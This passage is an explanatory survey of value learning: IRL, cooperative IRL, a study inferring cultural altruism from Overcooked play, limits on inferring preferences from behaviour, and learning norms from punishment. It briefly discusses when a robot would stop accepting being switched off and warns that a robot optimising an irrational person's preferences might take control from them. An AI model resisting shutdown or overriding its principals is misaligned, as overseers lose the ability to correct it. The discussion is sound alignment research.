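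The model also assumes that people don't change how they choose while the system observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even work on uncertain or error-prone people has usually made this assumption. But someone in the first minute of an unfamiliar game is still learning what the options are worth, and may keep an onion only because they haven't yet thought of sharing it.

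### Teaching a robot that knows it is learning

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person who acts as if unobserved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with this. First, a robot that infers from people's morning routines that coffee is rewarding, and adopts that reward as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. Second, making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach, which is harder to fix. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and let the learner try the machine.

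Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it sees what the human does. Since both do well only if the human's aims succeed, the human has a reason to help the robot learn θ, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

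They illustrate this with a human who wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples:

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot then makes | Robot's items are worth |
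|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

A human who takes the option with the higher immediate value makes two staples, and the robot concludes that staples are what matter. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better-informed choice. The action that best teaches the robot is therefore not always the one with the highest immediate value, and a robot that assumes otherwise may misread people who are trying to help it.

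Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with 500 randomly chosen reward functions in a simulated navigation task. The robot learned more from a demonstrator who visited several rewarding places than from one who went straight to the best place and stayed there. It did best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable (a middling β). If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

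However, the demonstrators were algorithms, and people may find such teaching difficult. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that a person would have to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so an ordinary good demonstration could be easier to give. The games also take a lot of computation to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster method that also doesn't require assuming the human is rational. Its speed let them solve larger problems, though still in simulation.

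Uncertainty about θ also gives a robot a reason to accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) that a robot that is unsure of its objective and believes the person is perfectly rational will always let that person switch it off. The guarantee fails if the person is even slightly irrational. The incentive also weakens as the robot grows more confident about what the person wants, and a robot that assumes people care about fewer things than they do will become confident too soon. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the objectives the robot considers include the person's real one.

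Hadfield-Menell also describes this work as a one-robot, one-human model of the world. A robot in a care home would have to learn from dozens of people who want different things.

### Two kitchens and a bridge

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system could use IRL to learn a cultural group's values by observation, as a child does. The University of Washington team recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had suggested that Latino Americans tend to put more weight on the welfare of the group, so the team expected the Latino participants to help more.

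Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks work in separate kitchens. A cook puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further. The left-hand cook can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this leaves less time to make soup.

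Each person played three 60-second rounds, on the left in the first and third and on the right in the second. The other cook was a computer program, though participants did not know this. In the first and third rounds, the program played on the right and called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, it played on the left and shared onions with half of the participants but never with the rest.

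In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. People whose partner shared in the second round roughly doubled their own sharing in the third, while those whose partner did not share gave about as much as before.

The team trained the AI on the first round only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each of which began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Players put the onion on the bridge in 476 traces (16%). Under the simple model above, with β = 1, this implies that they valued sharing an onion about 1.65 less than using it. The team then trained four reward functions: one on the Latino players' traces, one on the White players', one on all the traces that ended in sharing and one on all the others.

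The reward function was a small neural network that took in 18 numbers describing the state of the game, such as where the cook stood relative to the stove and whether there was an onion on the bridge. Training adjusted the reward step by step, as in the onion example above.

Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot, as expected for people trying to make soup. The Latino group's function assigned a higher value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and an onion in the other cook's hands. The team also calculated the ratio of the reward for a sharing trip to the reward for a cooking trip. This ratio was highest for the function trained only on sharing, followed by the Latino group's function, the White group's function and the never-sharing function.

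They then applied the rewards to six new kitchens without further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of these, more in two and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained ratio was higher than the White-trained one in every kitchen, and both ratios were relatively high where helping was quick.

The last test replaced the kitchens with decisions about donating money. One agent started with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both paid an expense of 1 unit or occasionally 2, and the first agent decided whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit. From time to time, the first agent received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one received 2. By a rough calculation, the first agent earned about 1.25 units a step and spent 1.2, so it had little to spare, while the poorer one earned about 0.25 and could not cover its expenses without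 help.

The researchers gave each agent a reward of 1 for having money, a penalty of 1 for running out, and a smaller reward if the other agent had money. The smaller reward came from the onion game and was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one. The Latino-trained agent donated more often. Both agents tended to donate when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out.

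### Did the system learn altruism?

The University of Washington announced that the AI had learned each group's degree of altruism and could apply it in a new situation. Oliveira and colleagues define altruism as acting to benefit others even to one's own disadvantage. The university's claim has some merit. Unlike the care-home robot, which was considerate only to avoid a scolding, the trained agents received a reward that depended on what the other agent had, so they would share even with nobody there to approve or object.

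But Oliveira and colleagues decided in advance what the system could learn. They chose the 18 numbers by judgement and adjusted them after seeing training results. The numbers covered whether the other cook had an onion, but not whether that cook had called for help, how far that cook had to walk or who was ahead on points. The researchers suggest that the learned rewards may capture fairness implicitly. The rewards seem unlikely to capture much of it, because the inputs left out most of what made the game unfair. A player who helps because the other is struggling could produce the same data as one who likes filling the bridge with onions.

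The researchers also made the link from onions to money by hand, as they acknowledge, matching "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". The donation task therefore tested little more, since the Latino-trained and White-trained agents differed only in their values of 0.27 and 0.08.

A simplified calculation shows how directly these numbers determine the result. Suppose donating one unit keeps the poorer agent in funds for one more step and raises by p the chance that the donor spends a step with nothing. Such a step lowers the donor's score by 2, because it loses the reward of 1 and incurs the penalty of 1. The Latino-trained agent gains 0.27 from donating and loses 2p on average, so it should donate whenever p is below 13.5%. For the White-trained agent, the limit is 4%. The agent with the higher number will therefore give more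 readily in almost any version of the task, and changing the length of the game or the expenses, as the researchers did, is unlikely to change which agent gives more.

A real test would be to have people from both groups play the donation game, as Oliveira and colleagues recommend. They say that if people behaved differently from the agents, the AI would be culturally misaligned. A study they cite gives some reason to expect differences. Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a change of description can alter generosity within one game, a weight learned from choices about onions may be a poor predictor of choices about money.

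The new kitchens are better evidence because the features kept their meaning there and needed no translation. The Latino-trained reward still favoured sharing more than the White-trained one did. But the study reports no human play in those kitchens either, so we don't know whether Latino and White players would have continued to differ by a similar amount.

What the players thought they were doing also matters. Their partner was a program, and the study did not record what they believed about it. Anyone who guessed that it was a program was not being altruistic in the usual sense. Participants received $2 for about ten minutes regardless of their score, so helping lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

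The system learned how much value each group's players, on average, seemed to place on the other cook having an onion. This is more than a record of who moved where, but it captures only one ingredient of altruism, and "learned altruism" suggests something much broader. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, is more cautious in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), calling the work an initial proof of concept.

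Oliveira and colleagues note that a system trained to mimic each group would also have matched its average behaviour. IRL also produces a reward that engineers can apply in another kitchen and partly read. An engineer who sees that a system puts a weight of 0.08 on other people having enough can consider whether that is acceptable and change it, which is much harder with a system that only mimics. The study didn't train a mimicking system for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better IRL would do in the new kitchens.

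### What a group average hides

The group averages differed by 0.10 onions per soup. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average, was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. These figures imply that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, and the rest is variation between people in the same group. The standard deviations were also larger than the averages. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, this suggests that many players shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

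A single reward fitted to several players' choices may not describe any of them. Suppose one player in five always shares and the other four never do. Together they share 20% of the time, so a system that fits one reward with β = 1 will again value sharing 1.39 lower than not sharing, because the choice model treats differences between players as randomness in one player's choices. An agent trained on this reward would share one onion in five with everybody, which none of the five players would do.

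Groups labelled by culture may also differ in other ways. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and men in the study shared more than women. The researchers report that this gender effect was twice the size of the difference between the cultural groups. The cultural difference remained after they controlled for gender, age and political orientation. But they sorted the training traces by cultural group alone, so the "Latino" reward may partly reflect the higher proportion of men in that group.

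Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests that a company could fine-tune its model to a specific culture before deploying it there. This could help with shared practices, such as a greeting or a rule about shoes indoors. It seems much less promising for a trait like generosity, since a system that expected every Latino user to be generous and every White user to be less so would often be wrong, and many people would resent the assumption. The system could probably learn more from a few of a person's own choices than from the person's ethnicity. Under the cooperative approach, the system could more sensibly use a group average as a tentative first guess about θ and revise it after seeing what the person does.

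## Why behaviour alone does not settle what people value

The estimate of how generous the onion players were depended on how carefully the observer assumed they chose. That was uncertainty about a single number. A real observer knows much less than this about how people decide, since people also forget, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching can establish what people want unless the observer already assumes something about how they decide. Their argument has four premises:

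1. What a person does results from what the person wants together with how the person decides.
2. An observer sees neither of these, only what the person does.
3. Many combinations of wants and ways of deciding produce exactly the same conduct.
4. Choosing the simplest combination does not pick out the right one.

If all four are true, anyone who infers values from conduct relies on an assumption that did not come from watching people.

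### Three readings of one cigarette

Suppose a resident of the care home goes out to the terrace every evening and lights a cigarette. A robot whose job is to help has to work out what the resident wants, and at least three accounts fit:

| Resident | Wants | Way of deciding | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | To smoke | Takes the better option | A lighter |
| Weak-willed | To stop | Gives in to whatever tempts most at the time | Cigarettes out of reach |
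| Contrary | To stop | Always takes the worse option | Cigarettes out of reach |

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which is the way the person decides. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so the pair (p, R) fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π.

Watching the resident in other situations can rule out some pairs. Suppose a carer offers every morning to lock the cigarettes away. The weak-willed resident isn't tempted at that hour and accepts, while the contented one refuses. But the contrary resident also refuses, because accepting would serve their aim of stopping. The contented and contrary residents act alike in every possible situation, because the contrary one has both the opposite aim and the opposite way of deciding, and the two reversals cancel out.

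Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. They add that if a system knows nothing about the reward, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the maximum possible loss.

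*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that records of behaviour limit how accurately a procedure can infer what people want. Suppose two people have identical records, but only one wants the lighter. A procedure that uses only the records must treat both alike. If it is right about one with probability q, it is right about the other with probability at most 1 − q, so for at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Longer records of the same kind do not change this limit.

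This problem is worse than an older one, which arises even if the observer knows exactly how people decide. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always fit someone's choices perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the carer who went round behind the chairs nine times in ten, this gives −0.11 for going round and −2.30 for crossing in front of the television. Such a reward is just the copied policy in another form, and it would wrongly favour going round in a hall where that takes a minute. Observers can reduce this ambiguity by watching the same person in different surroundings. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to fix the reward up to a constant. But observers cannot tell the contented resident from the contrary one, however many environments they watch them in.

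We can sensibly rule out the contrary resident by assuming that nobody reliably does the opposite of what they want, but the resident's conduct does not show that this assumption is true. Sensible people with opposite aims can also act alike. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has to call or fold at the end of a poker hand against Bob. Her full house beats anything he could hold except four tens, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. Seeing Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would help us tell which she wants, but only if we already assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

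### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Scientists face a similar problem when they draw a curve through a set of points, since infinitely many curves fit. They usually choose a simple one, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same habit would rule out the contrary resident. They measure the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

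Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the person's conduct with very little extra code, by feeding the reward to the planner. So no pair can be much simpler than the conduct itself. Three nearly empty pairs come close to this minimum:

- A planner that always produces this conduct, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes whatever pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
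- The second pair with both parts reversed.

Neither account would be useful to a robot designed to help the resident. The first implies that the resident smokes automatically and wants nothing, while the second implies that they want everything they do, including spilling the ash.

Simplicity also does not distinguish an aim from its opposite. The program for the contrary resident differs from the one for the contented resident by a couple of minus signs. A strict rule might count even those, but the programming language would determine which version was shorter.

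Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any account we would find reasonable is longer than the empty ones. This is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined "reasonable". Their main evidence is how much detail such an account would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the size of each such error for each person. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and the same person's answers can change with the order of the questions. An account would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it as well as about the person it describes.

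The conjecture seems likely to be right, but the argument does not depend on it. Even if the reasonable account were short, its mirror image would be about as short. The result does depend on using a natural programming language, in which reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list takes only a few symbols. Designing a language in which the right account was the shortest would require knowing the right account first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time, or that limit the complexity of the planner or the reward separately, and find that these do not solve the problem either.

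They see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. The alignment researcher Abram Demski makes a related claim that a learner cannot infer norms directly from what people do. The low rate of hand-washing on the Dutch wards, for example, fits both a rule that has died out and a rule still in force that people keep breaking. Seeing how people react to each other helps, but reactions are behaviour too, and someone may speak sharply either to enforce a norm or because they slept badly.

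### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

In practice, most engineers assume that the planner is the noisy chooser from the last section, who picks better actions more often, and infer only the reward. Others try to learn the planner from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, describes a system that learns the link between behaviour and reward directly. But the system needs examples for which somebody already knows the reward.

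Whatever engineers assume about how preferences lead to behaviour will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of this relationship would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. So it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same researchers, studies this question. It compares two rewards by how similarly the rewards rank all possible policies, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the opposite ranking). Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5, so a guarantee that the error is no more than 0.5 is of little use.

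An error in β is harmless on this measure, because it rescales the whole reward without changing the ranking. (It changed the onion players' estimated generosity only because that calculation also used a fixed loss of score.) An error in how much people discount the future can do harm. Suppose the resident counts later effects at 90% of their size, and we infer that smoking is worth 5 units more to the resident than not smoking. One reward that fits is 5 units of pleasure now and no later harm. Another is 905 units of pleasure now and 1,000 units of later harm, since 905 − 900 = 5. A resident with either reward behaves the same. But if we wrongly assume that the resident counts later effects at 91%, the second reward comes to 905 − 910 = −5, which implies that the resident should not smoke. With larger numbers, an even smaller error would reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that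 if the assumed discount is wrong at all, there is no guarantee of getting below 0.5 on this measure.

The same holds for errors about what actions lead to. Suppose someone on a slippery floor tries to step right and is equally likely to go straight, veer up or veer down. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these results. Another takes away 1 point for going straight and gives 2 points for veering either way. Both average 1 point on the slippery floor, so they lead to the same behaviour there, but they lead to opposite moves on a dry floor. A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer in a similar way, because the person plans for one floor while the observer assumes another.

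Small errors about how people behave can also matter. A resident who very slightly prefers smoking might smoke on 50.5% of evenings, and one who very slightly prefers not to might smoke on 49.5%. It would take roughly 10,000 evenings to tell them apart. A mistake about someone so indifferent does little harm, but Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even when every candidate reward must have the same overall size.

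These are worst-case results, in which a single awkward pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. A learner that favours small numbers would choose the reward of 5 and ignore the one with 905 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some rewards in advance could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is not among those ruled out. With smoking, it easily could be, because many smokers would describe smoking roughly as a large pleasure now and a greater harm later.

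Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct cases in which a tiny error about the person gives a very large error in the reward, but they consider such cases contrived. Under a further condition, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones in the situations the person meets, and c is a positive constant. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making the chocolate better should not make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition. But in their experiments with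 several simulated biases and some human players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Their proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. Much of the disagreement seems to come from this assumption. The two smoking rewards (5 and 0 versus 905 and −1,000) were a problem because the resident's choices were consistent with both. When the data single out one reward, a roughly correct model of the person may be good enough.

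Engineers have reason to look for better models of how people choose. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating people as noisy choosers, who depart from the best option only through random error, made it far harder to infer what they valued than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. A learner that treated this person as a noisy chooser concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much worse than the distant one. It would also wrongly infer that a smoker who never thinks beyond the next hour doesn't much mind lung disease.

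Work from 2026 also finds that what an observer can learn depends on what it can assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If we assume only that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, we can learn which option is best for them, but not necessarily how the others compare. Someone who settles on thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies to documentaries. If we assume instead that their estimates of the options become accurate but their choices stay noisy, we can learn how all the options compare, because they still sometimes pick worse ones. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned reward works in new settings about as well as the demonstrator does, as long as some reward close to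 the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. This condition covers slightly odd people, but not the weak-willed resident, whose behaviour looks like that of someone with the opposite aim.

### Choices and considered preferences

Economists have long distinguished revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed treating a choice of one option over another as showing a preference for the chosen option. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that both kinds of preference have drawbacks. Armstrong and Mindermann accept revealed preference as an approximation, but warn that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

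A third notion is the preference a person would endorse on reflection. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) calls this a considered preference and defines it as what people would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many social media users, for example, complain about heated online arguments but still click on posts that provoke outrage. A feed that learns from clicks will show them more of those posts.

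This is a better target than revealed preference, but the definition doesn't include a way to find it. Someone has to decide how much information and self-control are enough. A robot could explain the health risks to the resident, offer nicotine patches and ask again in the morning, when the craving is weaker. If the resident then chose to stop, that would be good evidence of a considered preference. But a resident of 92 might think it over calmly and decide that there is little point in stopping now. Anyone who calls the morning's answer the real one and the evening's a lapse is already assuming something about how this person goes wrong.

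### How people manage to read one another

People infer each other's aims all the time, and they often agree about them. Anyone who saw the resident throw away a full packet on Monday and buy another on Tuesday would probably say the resident was trying to stop and failing. This might seem to show that the argument is wrong somewhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to people too. Since people do reach similar judgements, they must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and these assumptions can't come from simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. Human understanding is therefore consistent with all four premises, including the one about simplicity, but it shows that something other than simplicity can let an observer infer what people value from their behaviour. It also suggests that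 the assumptions needn't be perfect to be useful.

Some assumptions about what people want are very safe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer what the players believed about the effects of serving in different directions. The study reverses the usual problem, because the researchers took the aim as given and inferred part of how the players decided.

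Other assumptions are less widely shared. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Engineers who build in their own assumptions may therefore include their culture's idea of a mistake. A system could instead learn the assumptions from people's judgements about each other in novels, advice columns and court reports. But it would then have to make a further assumption about people, that these judgements are sincere and mostly correct.

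### What people say, regret and correct

We rarely have only behaviour to go on, since people also tell us what they want and where they think they went wrong. The resident may say "I wish I could stop", regret last night's cigarette, or tell the robot off for bringing the lighter. This evidence challenges the premise that an observer sees only what people do. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* accepts that direct and reliable statements of preference can distinguish between people whose other records are identical.

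How much the resident's remark helps depends on how reliable such remarks are. Suppose the robot initially considers the contented and weak-willed accounts equally likely, and assumes that a contented smoker would make this remark one time in ten and a weak-willed one seven times in ten. Hearing the remark then makes the weak-willed account seven times as likely as the contented one. If the robot assumed that both kinds of smoker were equally likely to make the remark, it would learn nothing from hearing it. If it assumed that people usually say the opposite of what they mean, it would conclude that the resident was contented. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, speech is part of the policy, so the robot has to interpret it like any other action.

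The robot doesn't need a full theory of human error. It only needs to assume that what people say about their aims is more often true than false. This also makes it less likely that a resident who tells everyone how enjoyable smoking is actually wants to stop. It seems reasonable to build in this assumption, but it can fail. Because other people disapprove of smoking, some smokers say they want to stop when they don't. Regret and correction are usually harder to fake when they require a sacrifice, such as paying for a course or giving the cigarettes away.

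In the discussion under Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter suggests that an AI could first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and learn the values later. Someone replies that this assumes people may be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go, which is better than most such assumptions but could still be wrong. The first commenter agrees, and admits to almost certainly being mistaken about how they want their own life to go, too.

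### Learning narrower aims

The argument matters most for what Shah calls ambitious value learning, in which a system learns a function that captures what humans care about and then pursues it better than humans could. It matters less for a robot that carries trays, which may not need to know what anyone ultimately values. A system meant to do better than people has to identify which of their actions were mistakes, and behaviour alone doesn't show this. It may also be dangerous for the system to assume it has identified them correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving the preferences of an irrational person as well as possible would take control away from that person. The discussion of Shah's essay raises the further doubt that people who hear the same moral arguments in a different order may end up with different aims, in which case there may be no single function to learn.

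Narrow value learning aims only to find out what someone wants within a particular task. The Google Maps work succeeded at this, improving people's routes without any theory of what they want from life. The four premises still hold in such cases, but less depends on getting the answer right. A driver who dislikes a suggested route can ignore it, so a wrong guess usually wastes only a few minutes. And a system that only needs to match people can copy their mistakes too. Skalse and Abate note that a reward inferred for imitation need not be what the person really wanted, as long as it helps the system to imitate.

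This approach seems right for most of what AI systems do today, although it doesn't avoid the problem completely. Suppose the resident tells the robot in the morning not to bring any cigarettes, and in the evening asks for one. The narrow aim "do what the resident asks" then gives two conflicting answers, and the robot can't choose between them without some view about which request was the mistake. The home could settle this with a rule, such as following the latest request. The robot would then have to know the home's rules, but it wouldn't have to work out what the resident really wants.

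## Learning a community's norms from compliance and punishment

A care home's rules are easier to learn from behaviour than a resident's real wishes are, because other people react when someone breaks a rule. From the sharp words about the television channel, the newcomer learned something about the rules that the viewer's own choices could not have shown. But to interpret a rebuke correctly, a machine needs some idea of why people punish and how much evidence one rebuke provides.

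### Why people punish the same conduct

Most theories of norms are about why people comply, according to the essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, try to explain why people punish. If a group reliably punishes some conduct, self-interested people will avoid it, which explains compliance. The puzzle is why people who suffered no harm would bother to punish, and how they all come to punish the same things.

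The model has one seller, two buyers who pay in advance, and no court to enforce contracts. Suppose the price is 100, a proper delivery costs the seller 55, and the seller values the next period's profits at 90%. Cheating one buyer saves 55. If only that buyer stays away in the next period, the seller loses a profit of 45, which counts as 40.5, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the loss counts as 81 and cheating doesn't pay. Punishment therefore deters cheating only if the other buyer, who lost nothing, joins the boycott.

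The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may regard a delivery two days late as worthless, while the other hardly notices. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a public source that classifies every delivery as wrongful or not, such as village elders stating custom or a merchants' guild issuing rulings. A buyer can accept a classification that differs somewhat from their own, as long as it protects them better than having no boycotts. The classification also has to be stable, because otherwise people couldn't learn from one boycott what will lead to another.

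A buyer joins a boycott over the other buyer's loss to keep the protection that joint boycotts provide. If one buyer stays out, the other concludes that the shared classification of wrongful conduct no longer suits that buyer, expects no future help and stops boycotting too. The seller can then cheat them both. On this account, a norm exists where members punish the same conduct because a shared source classifies it as wrong.

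Hadfield and Weingast wrote about law, where an identifiable body chooses the classification. The Knight essay also applies the theory to unwritten norms, where the classification exists only in what people do and believe. An observer can still look for two signs of how the group classifies an action. If people often do something and nobody punishes it, the group allows it. If people avoid something they would gain from doing, or are punished when they do it, the group probably forbids it.

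The idea that people punish to keep a norm from collapsing is most convincing for small groups. A boycott by two buyers fails if one drops out, but in a home with forty residents, nobody thinks the television rule will collapse because they kept quiet once. The Knight essay leaves the motive open and mentions two alternatives: people may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, or punishing may itself be a norm that others enforce. A machine that only has to learn the rules doesn't need to know which motive is right, as long as members do punish the same conduct.

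The theory also doesn't imply that the rules are fair. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the shared classification may ignore wrongs done to a peasant, so a machine that learns from punishment will learn the rules of those who can punish.

### Silly rules

Communities also punish conduct that harms nobody. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. They call a rule silly if compliance has no direct material effect on others, as with a dress code. They add that such rules are often far from silly to the people who follow them.

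Their main example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. A system trained by inverse reinforcement learning might work out that smoking the feathers doesn't help an arrow fly, and leave that step out. A behavioural clone would copy the smoking along with every personal quirk of the man it watched. When one man made very long arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him, and he alone did not socialise with the rest of the village. Such mockery helps an observer tell which pointless steps the community requires.

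Silly rules may help a group by showing its members whether people still enforce the norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members, each of whom either always punished violations or never did. When an important rule was at stake, a member gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise, so staying in the group was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. Members had to estimate the share of punishers from the bystanders they met.

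Suppose 60% of members really do punish violations, but something has shaken the members' confidence, so their estimate of 60% has the weight of only two observations (1.2 for and 0.8 against). After meeting one bystander who doesn't punish, a member's estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40%, which is a reason to leave. If the member also sees nine cases involving silly rules, and six of the ten bystanders in all punish, the estimate is 7.2/12, which is still 60%. The silly cases put nothing at risk but give the same information about who will punish.

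The simulations supported this when punishers lost little by punishing. After such a shock, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 time steps if nine in ten of their interactions concerned silly rules, and they had 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and the survivors lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner than those with few.

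But punishers also lose something by enforcing silly rules. When 60% of members are punishers, a member gains an average of about 0.1 from each important interaction, counting the half of the time they are the bystander. If a punisher loses 0.02 by taking part in each interaction, having nine silly interactions for every important one brings the total loss to 0.2. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly with this loss per interaction when members had no doubts about enforcement at first.

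Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found that silly rules may have a second benefit, which is to give agents practice in enforcing and complying with norms. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous and reduced the value of each berry to 1 point for the agent that ate it, but only after 100 steps, which made it very hard to learn which berry was to blame. In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo. Any agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could punish it with a beam. This taboo helped the agents. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved their results in the middle stages of learning. The published version, *Spurious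 normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

This result supports the idea that punishing is a skill that agents can practise on trivial cases. It doesn't show why people punish, because the game gave agents a shared classification of offenders and a reason to enforce it from the start. The game marked offenders and rewarded agents with a net 15 points, nearly the value of four berries, for hitting one.

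Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an AI system should learn to tell silly rules from important ones. Silly rules can differ from place to place for no reason, while important ones usually differ for a reason. When a system can't follow every rule, it should compromise on the silly ones. This is sensible, but the distinction is often hard for an outsider to make. Köster and colleagues describe a custom in parts of Latin America of adding a handful of ash when cooking maize. The cooks generally can't explain it except as tradition, yet the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. A robot that left out the ash because it took the custom for a silly rule would make a serious mistake. It seems safer for a system to treat a rule as possibly important until it has good evidence that breaking it does no harm.

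### From behaviour to a rule

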